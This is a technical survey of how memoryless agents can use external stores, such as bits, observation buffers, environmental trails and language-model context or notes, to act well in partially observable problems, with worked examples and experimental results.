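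Suppose such a rule exists and the agent follows it. Then each input (o, m) that can arise corresponds to exactly one belief. The agent can look up that belief, take the action a that is optimal for it, and write f(m, o, a). This policy is memoryless, but it takes the same action as the optimal policy after every history. No policy can do better, because the full history already contains all the information the store has about the hidden state.

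For a store made of bits, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that this number is always enough:

⌈log₂ |O|⌉ + ⌈log₂ |A|⌉ + ⌈log₂ u⌉

Here |O| is the number of observations, |A| is the number of actions, and u is the largest number of different beliefs that can go with any one observation. All three terms appear because the agent must write before it sees the next observation, so it cannot yet store its next belief. Instead, it stores its latest observation, its latest action and a number identifying its current belief, which is all it needs to apply Bayes' rule when the next observation arrives.

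The formula often gives more bits than the agent needs. For the cart it gives 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits, because a cart that remembers its whole trip always knows which of the three middle locations it is in and whether it is loaded. For the two-state problem, if both starting states are equally likely, it gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 bits. One bit is enough in both cases, because the agent does not have to distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same action. In the middle of the track, the cart's best move depends only on whether it is loaded, so it does not need to know its exact location.

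The kind of store matters as well as its size. If the store automatically keeps the most recent observations, the cart needs the last three, because with fewer it would lose the record of which end it came from while crossing the identical locations. A longer track would require more. If the cart can choose what to save, one observation is enough for a track of any length, because it can save "left end" or "right end" and ignore everything in between.

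Merging all histories that have the same future does not always give the smallest memory. *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory* (Ivanov, 2025) gives an example in which an agent sees five signals, each 0 or 1, and must then report whether at least three were 1s. A counter with four values (0, 1, 2, and 3 or more) is enough, so the agent needs two bits. After four signals, counts of 0 and 1 both lead to the answer "fewer than three". But merging these two cases would require more than four states overall, because the rule for updating the memory would then have to depend on how many signals have arrived.

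Some problems require more information than any finite store can hold. The two levers from earlier are an example if we treat which lever is better as a hidden state. The agent's belief depends on d, the left lever's net lead in results. Since d can be any whole number, there are infinitely many possible beliefs. The optimal policy always pulls the lever that d favours, but a finite store must eventually record two values of d the same way, even though they will later require different levers.

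The loss can still be tiny. With a three-bit counter, the lever-puller averages 0.8999 per pull in the long run, against 0.9 for an agent that knows which lever is better. In any finite POMDP with discounting, a large enough finite store allows a policy to come as close to the optimum as one likes. This is because rewards after a late enough step barely affect the total, and only finitely many histories are possible before that step, so a finite store can record which one occurred.

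Eric Hansen's *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (1998) gives an algorithm that finds a finite-state controller within any chosen margin of the optimum. Of nine small test problems, five had small, exactly optimal controllers. For the other four, the algorithm built controllers with up to several hundred memory states without reaching the optimum. Ten bits are enough to label that many states, so finding a good policy was much harder than storing its memory.

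### What the agent still cannot see

Adding a store does not turn a POMDP into an MDP, even when it makes a memoryless policy optimal. Toro Icarte and colleagues show this with a recall task. The agent must take three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, in that order. It gets a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and it always sees the same observation. Its store holds the last action that it chose to save. This policy always succeeds:

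| Store | Action | Save it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | a₁ | Yes |
| a₁ | a₂ | Yes |
| a₂ | a₃ | Makes no difference |

Now suppose the agent tries a₂ first and saves it. The store then holds a₂, just as it does when the agent correctly takes a₁ and then a₂. Taking a₃ next earns 1 after the correct start, but nothing here because the sequence is already wrong. The same input and action therefore have different consequences depending on the past, so the inputs do not have the Markov property. The full state of the enlarged problem includes the original hidden state, the observation and the store, but the agent sees only the observation and the store.

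This can mislead a learning algorithm that looks only one step ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting with a₁ and following the table is worth 0.9² = 0.81, while starting with a₂ is worth 0. But a₂ leads to an input that is worth 1 when the agent follows the table, so the algorithm estimates the value of starting with a₂ as 0.9. It then switches to a₂, replacing a perfect policy with one that earns no reward.

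Exact values would prevent that mistake, but they do not guarantee that the agent finds the best policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this with a version that has two steps and four actions, numbered 0 to 3. The best sequence is 0 then 2, which earns 1. An agent that begins by acting at random averages −0.75 after opening with 0, because a second 0 loses 5. It averages 0.19 after opening with 1. If the agent improves its policy in small increments, it settles on 1 then 3, which earns 0.75. Changing only the first action to 0 would lower this to 0.5, and changing only the second to 2 would lower it to −0.5. Two bits are enough to represent the best policy, but the agent still settles on 1 then 3 however many bits it has.

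## Experiments with agents that write marks or read trails

A memoryless policy with a large enough store can do as well as an agent that remembers, but a learning agent still has to discover what to write. This has been the main difficulty in experiments since the 1990s. Agents have learned what to write more easily when a designer limited their options or gave them guidance beyond the reward. They have also learned to read marks that they did not choose to make.

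### One bit and two loading places

In 1999, Peshkin and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on five small problems. One problem needed no memory. The other four were an 11-state maze and three versions of the load–unload problem. In these four, the agent had one external bit and two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it.

Both algorithms wait until the end of a trial before they learn from it. The first, Sarsa(1), moves its estimate for every action in the trial towards the total reward that followed. The second, VAPS(1), is a simplified version of an algorithm by Baird and Moore. It changes its estimate for each action in proportion to

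N − E[N]

where N is the number of times the agent took that action on a given input during the trial, and E[N] is the number one would expect from its current policy.

Both algorithms easily solved the three simplest problems. Peshkin and colleagues then ran each algorithm 50 times, with 1,000 trials per run, on two harder versions of load–unload. A trial ended with a penalty of 1 if the cart had not finished within four times the number of steps in the best solution. On the ordinary track with five locations, most runs of both algorithms reached the optimal 9 steps and stayed there, although a few found the best policy and then lost it.

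The last problem adds a second loading place, where picking up a load leads to a penalty instead of a reward. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy, but Sarsa(1) did not. Suppose the cart has learned to make each correct move with probability 0.95, but in one trial it takes a wrong turn that had probability 0.05. Sarsa(1) moves its estimates for all of these actions, including the correct ones, towards the same penalty. Under VAPS(1), a correct move has a weight of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and the wrong turn has a weight of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the penalty affects the wrong turn 19 times as much as each correct move.

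Peshkin and colleagues designed this problem to expose the weakness in Sarsa(1), so the results do not show that VAPS(1) is better in general. They do show that an agent can learn from reward alone to use one bit, at least when the best solution takes only nine steps.

### Memory for a robot arm

Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States*, replaced the bits with a short row of numbers that could take any value. The agent writes by adding to them:

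m′ = m + w + noise

Here m is the store's current content, w is the agent's instruction, and the noise has a variance of one millionth. The store held seven numbers for tasks with a simulated robot arm and four for a simpler navigation task.

A neural network produced both the movements and the instructions to the store. Training such a network from reward alone is hard because it has to learn what to write and how to use it at the same time. Zhang and colleagues instead used guided policy search. For each starting situation, a simple controller, or "teacher", learns to do the task with access to the full state. It controls both the movements and what goes into the store. The network then learns to copy the teachers using only the observation and the contents of the store. Training also penalises each teacher for differing from the network, which favours memory contents that help the network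 act correctly.

In one task, the arm had to put a peg into one of two holes. The network received the position of the correct hole only at the first step, before the arm could move. The network with a store learned to reach both holes, while a network without memory always went to the same one. Zhang and colleagues also trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. It moved the peg to a point between the holes. A hybrid of the LSTM and the memoryless network did better, but not as well as the network with a store.

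In another task, the arm had to slide a plate or a bottle into a horizontal or vertical slot. The memoryless network succeeded in three of the four combinations. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a network can "offload" memory onto the arm by holding the joints at slightly different angles or moving them at different speeds depending on what has happened. The policy can read the arm's position at the next step, so the arm serves as external memory, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

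The teachers were essential to these results. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with the same kind of store using reward-weighted regression, a method without teachers. This method failed on both arm tasks and solved the navigation task from only one of four starting points. The experiments therefore show that a memoryless network can learn to use a store if something else works out what to write.

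### False records

In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues returned to learning from reward alone. In their problem, a hidden force sends the agent down 90 per cent of the time when it tries to move up, until it presses a button. One bit of memory is enough to solve this problem, but neither of the first two standard algorithms they tried learned to use it reliably.

One difficulty is that the agent can write "off" while the force is still on. It then gets the same input as when the force really is off and the reward can be reached quickly. A learning algorithm that relies on its value estimate for the next input therefore gives a high value to writing the false record.

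The same error makes a one-step algorithm abandon the perfect policy in the recall task, where the agent must take a₁, a₂ and a₃ in that order. Saving a₂ at the first step leaves the store in the same state as the correct first two steps, so the algorithm values this worthless start at γ and the correct one at only γ². Toro Icarte and colleagues call such an error a "non-Markovian shortcut". In their tests on this task, the one-step algorithm Q-learning kept switching between the perfect policy and one that earned nothing.

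Bits make the problem worse because they allow more false shortcuts. Suppose the agent has two bits and uses one string to mean "a₁ and a₂ are done". It can write that string at the first step while taking any of the three actions, so there are three false shortcuts. If the store can hold only an action the agent has taken, a₂ is the only first action that leads to the misleading input.

One remedy is to look further ahead. An algorithm that adds up the rewards over all three steps of the recall task calculates that starting with a₂ earns 0. In the button problem, an algorithm did far better when it looked 20 steps ahead than when it looked 5 steps ahead. Peshkin and colleagues had avoided the difficulty by using algorithms that learn from whole trials. Even then, bits remained harder to use. When Toro Icarte and colleagues tried Sarsa(λ) with one bit, it learned to control the bit only when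 it used whole trials, and its performance was unstable.

A larger store can also help. If the store holds the last two saved actions, it contains a₁ and a₂ after the correct start but only a₂ after the wrong one. The two inputs then differ, so the high value of the first no longer affects the value of the second.

### Buffers that hold only real observations

Toro Icarte and colleagues' main proposal was to let the agent store only real events, by choosing which observations to save in a buffer. A second version also stores the action taken each time. A buffer also requires fewer actions: six bits of memory multiply the number of actions by 64, whereas a buffer of any length only doubles it, because the agent just chooses whether to save with each action.

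They compared these buffers with LSTMs on six problems, with 30 runs for each method. All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Two of the problems have three rooms that open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. In one of them, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, so an agent in the hallway has to remember which rooms it has checked. Agents with a six-entry buffer solved both hallway problems, while agents with an LSTM did no better than an agent that acted at random.

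Two more problems use small grids where the agent sees only the nine cells near it. In one, it has to open two doors in the right order, and in the other, it has to remember an object and find the matching one. Every run with a three-entry buffer ended in a good policy, but about half of the LSTM runs ended in poor ones.

The last two problems were the Atari games Pong and Seaquest. The agent saw one frame at a time, and a single frame does not show which way things are moving. In Pong, the buffer of chosen observations did about as well as a store that automatically kept the last three frames, which is unsurprising because the latest frames already show where the ball is going. The same buffer did better than an LSTM in Seaquest, but the buffer that also saved actions did badly in both games.

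Training with a buffer was usually faster, because the algorithm did not have to trace errors back through a long history. This table shows training speed on ordinary processors, with the LSTM's speed as 1:

| Problem | Saves observations | Saves observations and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway with a cookie | 9.85 | 8.24 |
| Hallway with keys | 5.37 | 4.32 |
| Two doors | 2.18 | 2.48 |
| Matching object | 2.80 | 2.40 |
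| Pong | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Seaquest | 1.06 | 0.21 |

On graphics processors, the buffer of observations was 1.71 to 2.94 times as fast as the LSTM. The buffer that also saved actions was again slower than the LSTM in the two Atari games, which Toro Icarte and colleagues found surprising.

The hallway problems may overstate the advantage over LSTMs, since the group knew from earlier work that PPO with an LSTM struggled on them. Buffers of real events can also mislead an agent. In another version of the recall task, the agent takes three actions, each 0 or 1. The best sequence is 0, 1, 0, which earns 3, while any sequence that begins 1, 0 loses 100. If the buffer holds only the last saved action, it contains a 1 both after the correct start 0, 1 and after a mistaken first move of 1. An exploring agent sometimes makes that mistake and then loses 100 by choosing 0. It therefore learns to avoid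 0 whenever the buffer contains a 1, and never completes the best sequence. A longer buffer removes the problem.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests memories on tasks where old information goes out of date and the agent has to replace it. It finds that memories that learn when to forget do better on these tasks than memories with a rigid structure. LSTMs can learn when to forget, so their poor results in 2020 may not carry over to these tasks.

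### Extra guidance on what to store

An agent can use the error behind false shortcuts to detect that it needs more memory. In the recall task, the one-step estimate for starting with a₂ is γ, while the average of the rewards that follow is 0. The two estimates would agree if the agent's inputs had the Markov property.

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turned this gap into a general test. They prove that the gap is zero for every policy in an MDP, and that if any policy in a POMDP has a nonzero gap, almost every policy does. An agent can measure the gap without knowing what the hidden states are.

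The test misses some cases. In one example from Allen and colleagues, the agent sees two colours in turn, then must go up if they belong to the same family and down if they do not. Before it acts, neither colour alone makes a reward more likely, so both estimates are zero for every observation and there is no gap. Adding one bit of memory with a randomly chosen update rule almost always produces a gap.

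Allen and colleagues then trained agents to reduce the gap as well as to earn reward. They tested this on four large problems, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, with 30 runs each. The agents did significantly better than ordinary agents with the same kind of memory. In the larger of two problems that involve finding and collecting valuable rocks, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. On small problems, both kinds of agent were already nearly optimal, so the extra training made little difference.

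The memory in the four large problems was inside a neural network. But the test only requires the content of the memory to be part of the agent's input, so it applies equally to an external store.

Other methods add a reward for the writing itself. *Learning What to Memorize* gives the agent an internal incentive to save useful observations. *Mem-α* (2025) trains a language model to write notes, and finds that without a separate reward for their quality, the notes are disorganised and little help with later tasks. The task reward often comes long after the agent writes a record, so on its own it gives little indication of which records were useful.

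### Trails in a grid

An agent can also benefit from marks that it never chose to make. Martin and colleagues studied this in April 2026. They define an artifact as an observation that an agent can receive only if it received some other observation earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded corner in a book knows that the page was once unfolded.

Their theorem uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let H be a history of m observations that includes an artifact and the earlier observation it implies. Then there is a history H′ with m − 1 observations for which

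I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

where Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation. To prove this, remove the earlier observation, X, and split the information in the full history into two parts:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; X | H′)

The last term is the information X adds once H′ is known. It is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, from which X can be determined. The proof assumes the artifact reveals both what X was and when it occurred, which is more than the definition guarantees.

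The theorem concerns how much of a history an agent needs to predict its next observation. The experiments test the looser idea that a learner can manage with fewer weights if it sees a trail. The learner starts in one cell of a 13 × 13 grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in another. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The learner cannot see the walls or the goal, and each trip ends when it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

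Martin and colleagues first tested linear learners, which estimate the value of each action by multiplying every pixel they see by a weight and adding up the results. The smallest had 16 weights per action and the largest had 576. Each setting had 30 runs with different random seeds. These are the average total rewards, which equal the number of times the learner reached the goal:

| Weights per action | No trail | Shortest path | Random trail | Misleading trail | Self-made trail |
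|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 335 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 3,134 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,346 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 9,143 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 9,553 | 8,085 |

When the shortest path was visible, a learner with 16 weights per action reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights per action did without a visible path. It did about as well as a learner with 400 weights per action and no visible path.

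The misleading trail leads towards the goal and then veers away, yet the largest learner did as well with it as with the shortest path. Random trails also helped every learner except the smallest. The learners therefore cannot simply have been following the lines. More likely, any conspicuous mark makes it easier to tell one part of the grid from another. In support of this explanation, geometric shapes scattered over the grid also raised the average reward at every size.

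In the last experiment, the learner made its own trail, which appeared wherever it went and gradually faded. The average reward rose at every size, but by much less than with the shortest path. Martin and colleagues count a trail as a substitute for memory if a smaller learner with the trail does significantly better than a larger one without it. The self-made trail passed this test in one comparison, between a learner with 256 weights and the trail and one with 400 weights and no trail. This is weak evidence, because the learner with 256 weights did better than the one with 400 even when neither had a trail.

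Martin and colleagues also tested deep Q-networks, which estimate values with a neural network. The shortest path helped these too, but the gains were smaller. For example, a network with three layers of 16 units scored 4,313 with the path and 3,658 without it. The misleading trail never helped a smaller network do significantly better than a larger one. With the self-made trail, the networks failed to learn a good policy. They learn partly by replaying old experience, which is a poor guide when the trail keeps changing.

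### Fewer weights and less memory

Whether these learners replaced memory with a trail depends on what counts as memory. A stored bit records something about the current run, such as whether the load–unload cart is carrying a load. The weights in a value function instead record how good each action is for each input. They correspond to the entries in a policy table, which even a memoryless agent has to store.

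In the labyrinth with seventeen open tiles, the policy table has seventeen entries. If someone painted an arrow on every tile, the single rule "follow the arrow" could replace all seventeen entries. The agent would need less storage, but it could not tell from the arrows where it had been.

Fixed trails play much the same role in Martin and colleagues' grid. The pattern in each cell identifies the cell, and the goal never moves, so a learner that sees the whole image can choose the best action without any record of the run. The trail simplifies the rule that the weights have to express, rather than replacing such a record.

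For the smallest linear learners, a trail could make up for both a lack of weights and a narrow view, and the results don't separate these two effects well. Martin and colleagues reduced the number of weights by cropping the image, so a learner with 16 weights saw only the 16 pixels at the centre of its cell. About 10 per cent of the pixels are black, so roughly 30 of the 169 cells would look completely blank to this learner, which makes the grid partially observable for it. The deep Q-networks always saw the whole image, so their results separate the two effects better, and their gains from the trail were smaller.

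Martin and colleagues use "memory" more broadly, for an agent's whole capacity for learning. They call what a value function holds "procedural memory", the kind involved in habits. Weights do record the past in one sense, since earlier runs shaped them during training. On this definition, the shortest-path result is strong evidence that an environment can replace part of an agent's memory. It is not evidence that a trail can replace the cart's bit, because a fixed trail looks the same whatever the agent has done. The self-made trail does depend on the agent's past actions, but the learner did not need that information to find the goal.

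### Trails as records of the past

A better test of a trail as a record comes from biology. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain, and it leaves slime wherever it goes. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) first showed that the mould avoids this slime. Given a choice between a clean path and a slime-covered one, 39 of 40 moulds took the clean path. When both paths had slime, they showed no preference.

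Reid and colleagues then placed sugar behind a U-shaped barrier. A mould that only moves towards the sugar gets stuck in the U, so detecting where it has already been is useful. On clean agar, 23 of 24 moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. On agar already covered in slime, where a mould could not distinguish its own trail, only 8 of 24 did. These moulds also spent almost ten times as long in places they had already visited.

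Without the barrier, the slime coating made no measurable difference to the moulds' speed or the time they took, which suggests that it did not make the sugar harder to detect. The trail therefore seems to have helped by marking where the mould had been. The third of the moulds that escaped without a readable trail may have done so by chance or with the help of some internal record. Like the learner with the self-made trail, a mould does not decide when to write, since it leaves slime wherever it moves.

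A trail shared by many animals can hold information that no individual has. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate their building. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026) traces the word to the Greek for "mark" and "work", and describes the marked environment as a memory distributed across space and time. An ant can follow a pheromone trail to food without remembering the route or having travelled it before.

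*From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) presents a simplified model in which worms choose one after another between patches of food and leave pheromone that attracts later worms. The probability of choosing each patch changes according to the same equation as in cross-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning rule. The group learns which patch is best, although no worm remembers the outcome of an earlier choice. If the pheromone lasts too long, however, the worms may keep returning to a familiar patch and never try a new one. Evaporation prevents this, much as learning to forget helps an agent whose stored information goes out of date.

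Agents trained to leave marks can also help a group whose members only react to what they sense. In *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026), trained agents lay pheromone among 300 simulated ants that follow fixed rules. With these agents, trails formed in every setting of the main experiment, including those too noisy for the ants to form trails alone. But if the ants can barely sense the pheromone and their movements are very noisy, no policy for laying it can guide them.

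## Language models as memoryless policies over text

The agents in those experiments had to learn from scratch how to use a bit, a buffer or a trail. A language model can already read and write text, so text can serve as its external memory.

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model's weights stay fixed during use, so the probabilities vary only with its context, the text it can read at that moment. The model is therefore a memoryless policy whose observation is the context and whose action is the next token.

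Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, describe this as an MDP. The state s is the prompt plus every token so far, and each action a extends it:

s′ = s ⊕ a

where ⊕ joins the token to the end of the text. The state is therefore the whole history, which grows with every token, so calling the policy memoryless rules out very little.

Each token the model outputs is an action and is also added to the text, which serves as the model's memory. The model can only add to this text, unlike the load–unload cart, which could change its bit. Users' messages and search results go into the same text, so the memory also holds observations that the model did not write.

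### Where "stateless" is true

People often call language models stateless. Whether that is right depends on which system they mean:

| System | What carries over | Stateless? |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass (one run of the model, giving probabilities for one token) | Nothing inside the model | Yes |
| One session with a growing context | All the text so far | No |
| Successive sessions that share a note | The note | Only apart from the note |

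In practice, programs that run language models cache the numbers computed for earlier tokens between forward passes, to avoid computing them again. This cache gives the policy no memory beyond the text, because the weights and the text determine its contents. The model can rebuild a deleted cache from the text, apart from rounding errors.

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 100 without writing it down. The only random step is the program's choice of each token, and every chosen token goes into the text. The model therefore cannot draw a random number and store it outside the text between passes. If its internal computations favour 37, they do so because of the text, and a fresh copy of the model given the same text would also favour 37.

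The cache is redundant only while the text it was computed from is still in the context. Each token's cached numbers also reflect the text before it, so if a program drops the early text but keeps the cache for later tokens, the cache may hold information that the remaining text does not. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that this can happen with sliding-window attention, which lets each token draw directly only on a fixed number of tokens before it. For a true reset, the program must clear the cache and have the model read the remaining text again.

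A session has memory even though each forward pass does not. If a user gives a name in the first message, the model can use it in the tenth because the first message is still in the context. In a new session that starts with only a note, the model can use the name only if it is in the note or somewhere else the model can look.

Such a note has a large but finite capacity. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a note of 1,024 tokens could in principle hold about 17,600 bits, though far fewer if it has to be readable.

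### What written steps add

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of successive layers in each forward pass, however long the text is. This limits what the model can work out before it writes anything.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times and asks for the final order. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so an agent with seven bits of memory can track the order one move at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites this kind of task as one that probably lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Standard transformers that answer immediately cannot solve problems outside this class. But if the model writes down the arrangement after every move, each forward pass only has to apply one move to the latest arrangement.

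Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much a transformer gains from such intermediate steps. For an input of length n, they find:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every task a finite-state machine can do, and perhaps more |
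| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. At each step the transformer writes tokens that record what the machine did. It cannot overwrite earlier text, so to read a cell it has to find the latest record of a write to that cell.

The difficulty is recognising the cell. The machine's position is the sum of its moves, but attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens, computes averages. At step i it gives x/i for cell x, so the same cell looks different at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is to combine x/i with 1/i and rescale the result to a standard length, which makes i cancel out. The match between cells q and k is then

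(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 only if q = k.

Neighbouring cells can match almost as well, with a score of 0.990 for cells 2 and 3 and 0.999999995 for cells 100 and 101. The proof therefore assumes an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the tokens with the highest score. It also assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, that a token cannot attend to itself, and that the network can rescale selected parts of its internal data. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

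### A model with an unlimited store

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer that can write an unlimited number of steps can simulate any Turing machine. But a real model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic model with this limit is equivalent to a finite-state machine, so it cannot perform some computations no matter how long it runs.

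An external store removes the limit. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a store of unlimited size and proved that the combination can carry out any computation that a computer can. It works in a cycle:

1. A program fetches a prompt from the store and inserts the symbol from the current tape cell.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes instructions for what to put in the cell, which way to move and which prompt to use next.
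3. The program carries out these instructions in the store, and the cycle starts again.

The model keeps nothing from one cycle to the next. It simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, so it receives only about 30 different prompts, and one can check its response to each. The program does only pattern matching that a finite-state machine could do, so the combination's universality does not come from the program.

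The result does not depend on anything special about the model, since a table with 30 rows could replace it. The proof shows that a memoryless language model can act as a reliable processor while the store supplies the rest, but not that a model can plan well or decide for itself what to store.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, argue that the pattern matching still did some of the computation, and they remove it. In their construction, the model reads a string through a moving window two symbols wide and adds its output to the end of the string, so every symbol it writes eventually comes back into view, as in a queue. With one fixed set of instructions, gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to simulate the same universal machine. Some rules write two symbols for each one the window passes, so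 the string can grow far longer than anything the model reads at once. This model therefore also depends on unlimited storage outside its window.

### Reasoning after the context is cleared

Practical systems have only a small store. In 2025, several groups tested how well models work when a program repeatedly clears the context and keeps only a short text. The models were small or are now outdated, so their scores with a full context are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

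Aghajohari and colleagues tested this on mathematical reasoning. Their method, Delethink, lets a model reason for about 8,000 tokens, then replaces the context with the question, the first 100 tokens of the model's reasoning and the last 4,000 or so. They used reinforcement learning to train R1-Distill 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to reason this way for up to 24,000 tokens. On competition problems, it matched or beat the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens with nothing deleted.

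Resets also worked with models that had never trained with them. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 29.3 to 37.2 per cent for the 1.5B model and from 68.9 to 71.8 per cent for a 14B version. At least part of the gain probably comes from longer reasoning, since models without resets stopped improving at about 32,000 tokens, whereas models with resets continued to benefit from more. Forgetting itself is unlikely to have helped. Resets also reduce the computation needed for long reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 96,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on one H100 processor with Delethink and 27 months without it.

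Delethink keeps the most recent text whether or not it is useful. The model therefore has to repeat anything it will need after the next reset, just as the cart rewrites its 1 at every step. Crosswords test this because the model has to keep track of every word it has filled in. Two larger models without special training, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, did about as well with resets as without them on 7 × 7 puzzles, but did worse with resets on 14 × 14 puzzles.

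The amount of text that must be kept also depends on the model. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, reducing the carried text from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference to the R1-Distill models but clearly hurt Qwen3 on competition mathematics and programming. Chunks of 2,000 tokens were too short even for the R1-Distill models, which almost never finished within the token limit unless they had been trained with resets.

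A program can instead ask the model for a summary before each reset. Aghajohari and colleagues describe an earlier method, InftyThink, that produced these summaries in a fixed style learned from examples. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops this approach with reinforcement learning.

### Reading and searching with a short note

Long documents pose a different problem because the information comes from outside the model. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, had Qwen2.5 models read a document 5,000 tokens at a time. After each chunk, the model rewrote a note of up to 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answered a question using only the note. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 14B model and for two models that had the whole document in their context:

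| Document length in tokens | 14B with note | 14B with full text | 32B with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5 | 60.2 | 72.7 |
| 112,000 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 31.3 |
| 896,000 | 75.8 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 3.5 million | 71.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

The longest document required about 700 rewrites of the note, yet accuracy fell by only 9 points. The model retained early facts just as well as late ones. When some of the key facts were at the very beginning and the rest at the very end, accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher on average than when their positions were random.

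This success depended on reinforcement learning, without which accuracy with the note fell substantially as documents got longer. The task also suits a short note, because the model is given the question before the document and can leave out anything irrelevant to it. If the question came at the end, the note would have to cover any question someone might ask. The advantage shrinks on shorter documents packed with relevant information. On five such tests, the 14B model with a note averaged 51.0 per cent and the 32B model with the full text averaged 50.7 per cent.

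Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, studied a model that has to choose its own searches. At each turn, it writes a short passage that combines its reasoning with what it wants to remember, then either searches or answers. The program keeps only the latest passage, search and result. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on tasks with two questions each, then tested it on tasks with up to 16. These are the average numbers of questions answered correctly:

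| Questions in the task | MEM1, 7B | Untrained 7B, context cleared | Untrained 7B, full context | Untrained 14B, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

"Untrained" means without MEM1's training. Comparing the two untrained 7B columns shows the effect of clearing the context. Clearing it made little difference with two questions and helped with 16, but most of MEM1's advantage came from training. Even MEM1 answered only about 2 of the 16 questions. Its context never grew much beyond 1,000 tokens on average, compared with about 3,800 for the 14B model.

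MEM1 also did well on a simulated shopping site, where it scored 70.9, about the same as a 13B model that was trained for such tasks and kept its full context. Clearing the context of GPT-4o, which had not been trained for this, reduced its score there from 25.5 to 13.8. On tasks with a single question, MEM1 gave the exact answer 40.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for Search-R1, a model that keeps its full context and was trained on that task. Both figures are from Zhou and colleagues' table, although they call MEM1's score the highest.

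Zhou and colleagues found that a model with a cleared context may fail to stop at the right time, so at every turn the program gives it the number of turns left. An agent with a deadline needs the same countdown in its state. Zhou and colleagues also note that their training method requires a reward that a program can check, which many open-ended tasks lack.

### A note as an approximate belief

An agent that cannot see the whole state could act optimally if its note recorded its belief state, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Memory* that most language-model agents instead record one conclusion and discard the alternatives. In their main example, an online service fails to respond several times. The agent writes "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions, although the service may only have been limiting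 requests temporarily. Because the agent never tries the service again, it never finds out if the note is wrong.

Invented numbers can illustrate the loss. Suppose the service is permanently down with probability 0.6 and otherwise responds to each attempt with probability 0.5. Each attempt gives a reward of −1, and a response adds 10. The first attempt then has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 1. If it fails, the probability that the fault is temporary falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and a second attempt has an expected reward of 0.25. After two failures the probability is 0.14, and the agent should give up because a third attempt has an expected reward of −0.29.

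An agent that records the probability therefore tries up to twice. An agent that records only "API X failed" never tries. An agent with no note starts from a probability of 0.4 each time, so it keeps trying for as long as the service is down. Recording only the failure prevents these endless attempts, but it also prevents the two that were worth making.

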